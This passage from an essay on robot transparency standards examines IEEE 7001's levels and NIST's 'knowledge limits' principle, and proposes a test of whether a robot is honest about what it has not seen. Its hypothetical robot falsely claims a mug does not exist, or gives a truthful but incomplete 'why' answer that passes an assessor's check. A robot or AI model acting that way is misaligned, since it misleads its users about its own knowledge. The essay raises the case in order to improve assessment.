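A manufacturer might hope to rely on a published standard instead. IEEE 7001, from an international association of engineers, sets out testable levels of transparency for autonomous systems, and IEEE (2022) lists it as active. Winfield, Booth and colleagues, in *IEEE P7001*, described the draft in 2021. For users of robots, it had four defined levels above zero:

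| Level | What the robot must offer its users |
|---|---|
| 1 | A manual that explains how it behaves in different circumstances |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual |
| 3 | A function that answers "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | A function that answers "what would you do if…?" |

*Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) found no changes relevant to its work between the draft and the published standard. It includes a fifth level, a continuous explanation that adapts to the user. None of the user levels in either paper mentions uncertainty or missing knowledge.

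The standard's definition of transparency comes closer, because it requires information to be truthful and relevant to the causes of what the system did. A robot that says "there is no green mug" when there is one fails the truthfulness condition. One could also argue that the robot should mention the unseen cupboard, since it is part of why the robot chose the white cup. But an assessor checks only whether the feature for a given level is present. A robot with a working "why" function could pass by truthfully answering "because you asked for a cup", without mentioning the cupboard.

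A system can also comply by reaching level 1 for a single group of people, so a household robot could comply with a printed manual. Winfield and colleagues say that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading and that manufacturers should report the level for each group. They also warn that transparency may make people over-confident. The levels for accident investigators would be more useful for testing signals, because at level 4 the robot logs the reasons for its high-level decisions, and experimenters could compare these with what it told its owner.

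Designers may struggle to apply the levels. Schor and colleagues asked each of 22 designers, who worked on apps, financial software and other systems, about one of the first three levels in a scenario from the standard. Only four thought the level they were asked about suited the scenario, and half thought it did only under certain conditions.

Other guidance does mention the limits of what a system knows. A report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) lists "knowledge limits" among four principles for explainable AI. Under this principle, a system should operate only in conditions it was designed for and when it is confident enough in its output. That would discourage the robot from saying there is no green mug, but it doesn't require the robot to say which cupboard it has not seen. A model of transparency in *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018)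 includes uncertainty at its highest level, but only about future events, so it doesn't cover the robot's uncertainty about a mug that is already in the cupboard.

An assessor could extend level 3 of IEEE 7001 to test whether a robot is honest about gaps in its knowledge. The assessor would put a green mug in a cupboard the robot has never seen inside, ask for the mug, and then ask the robot why it brought a white cup instead.
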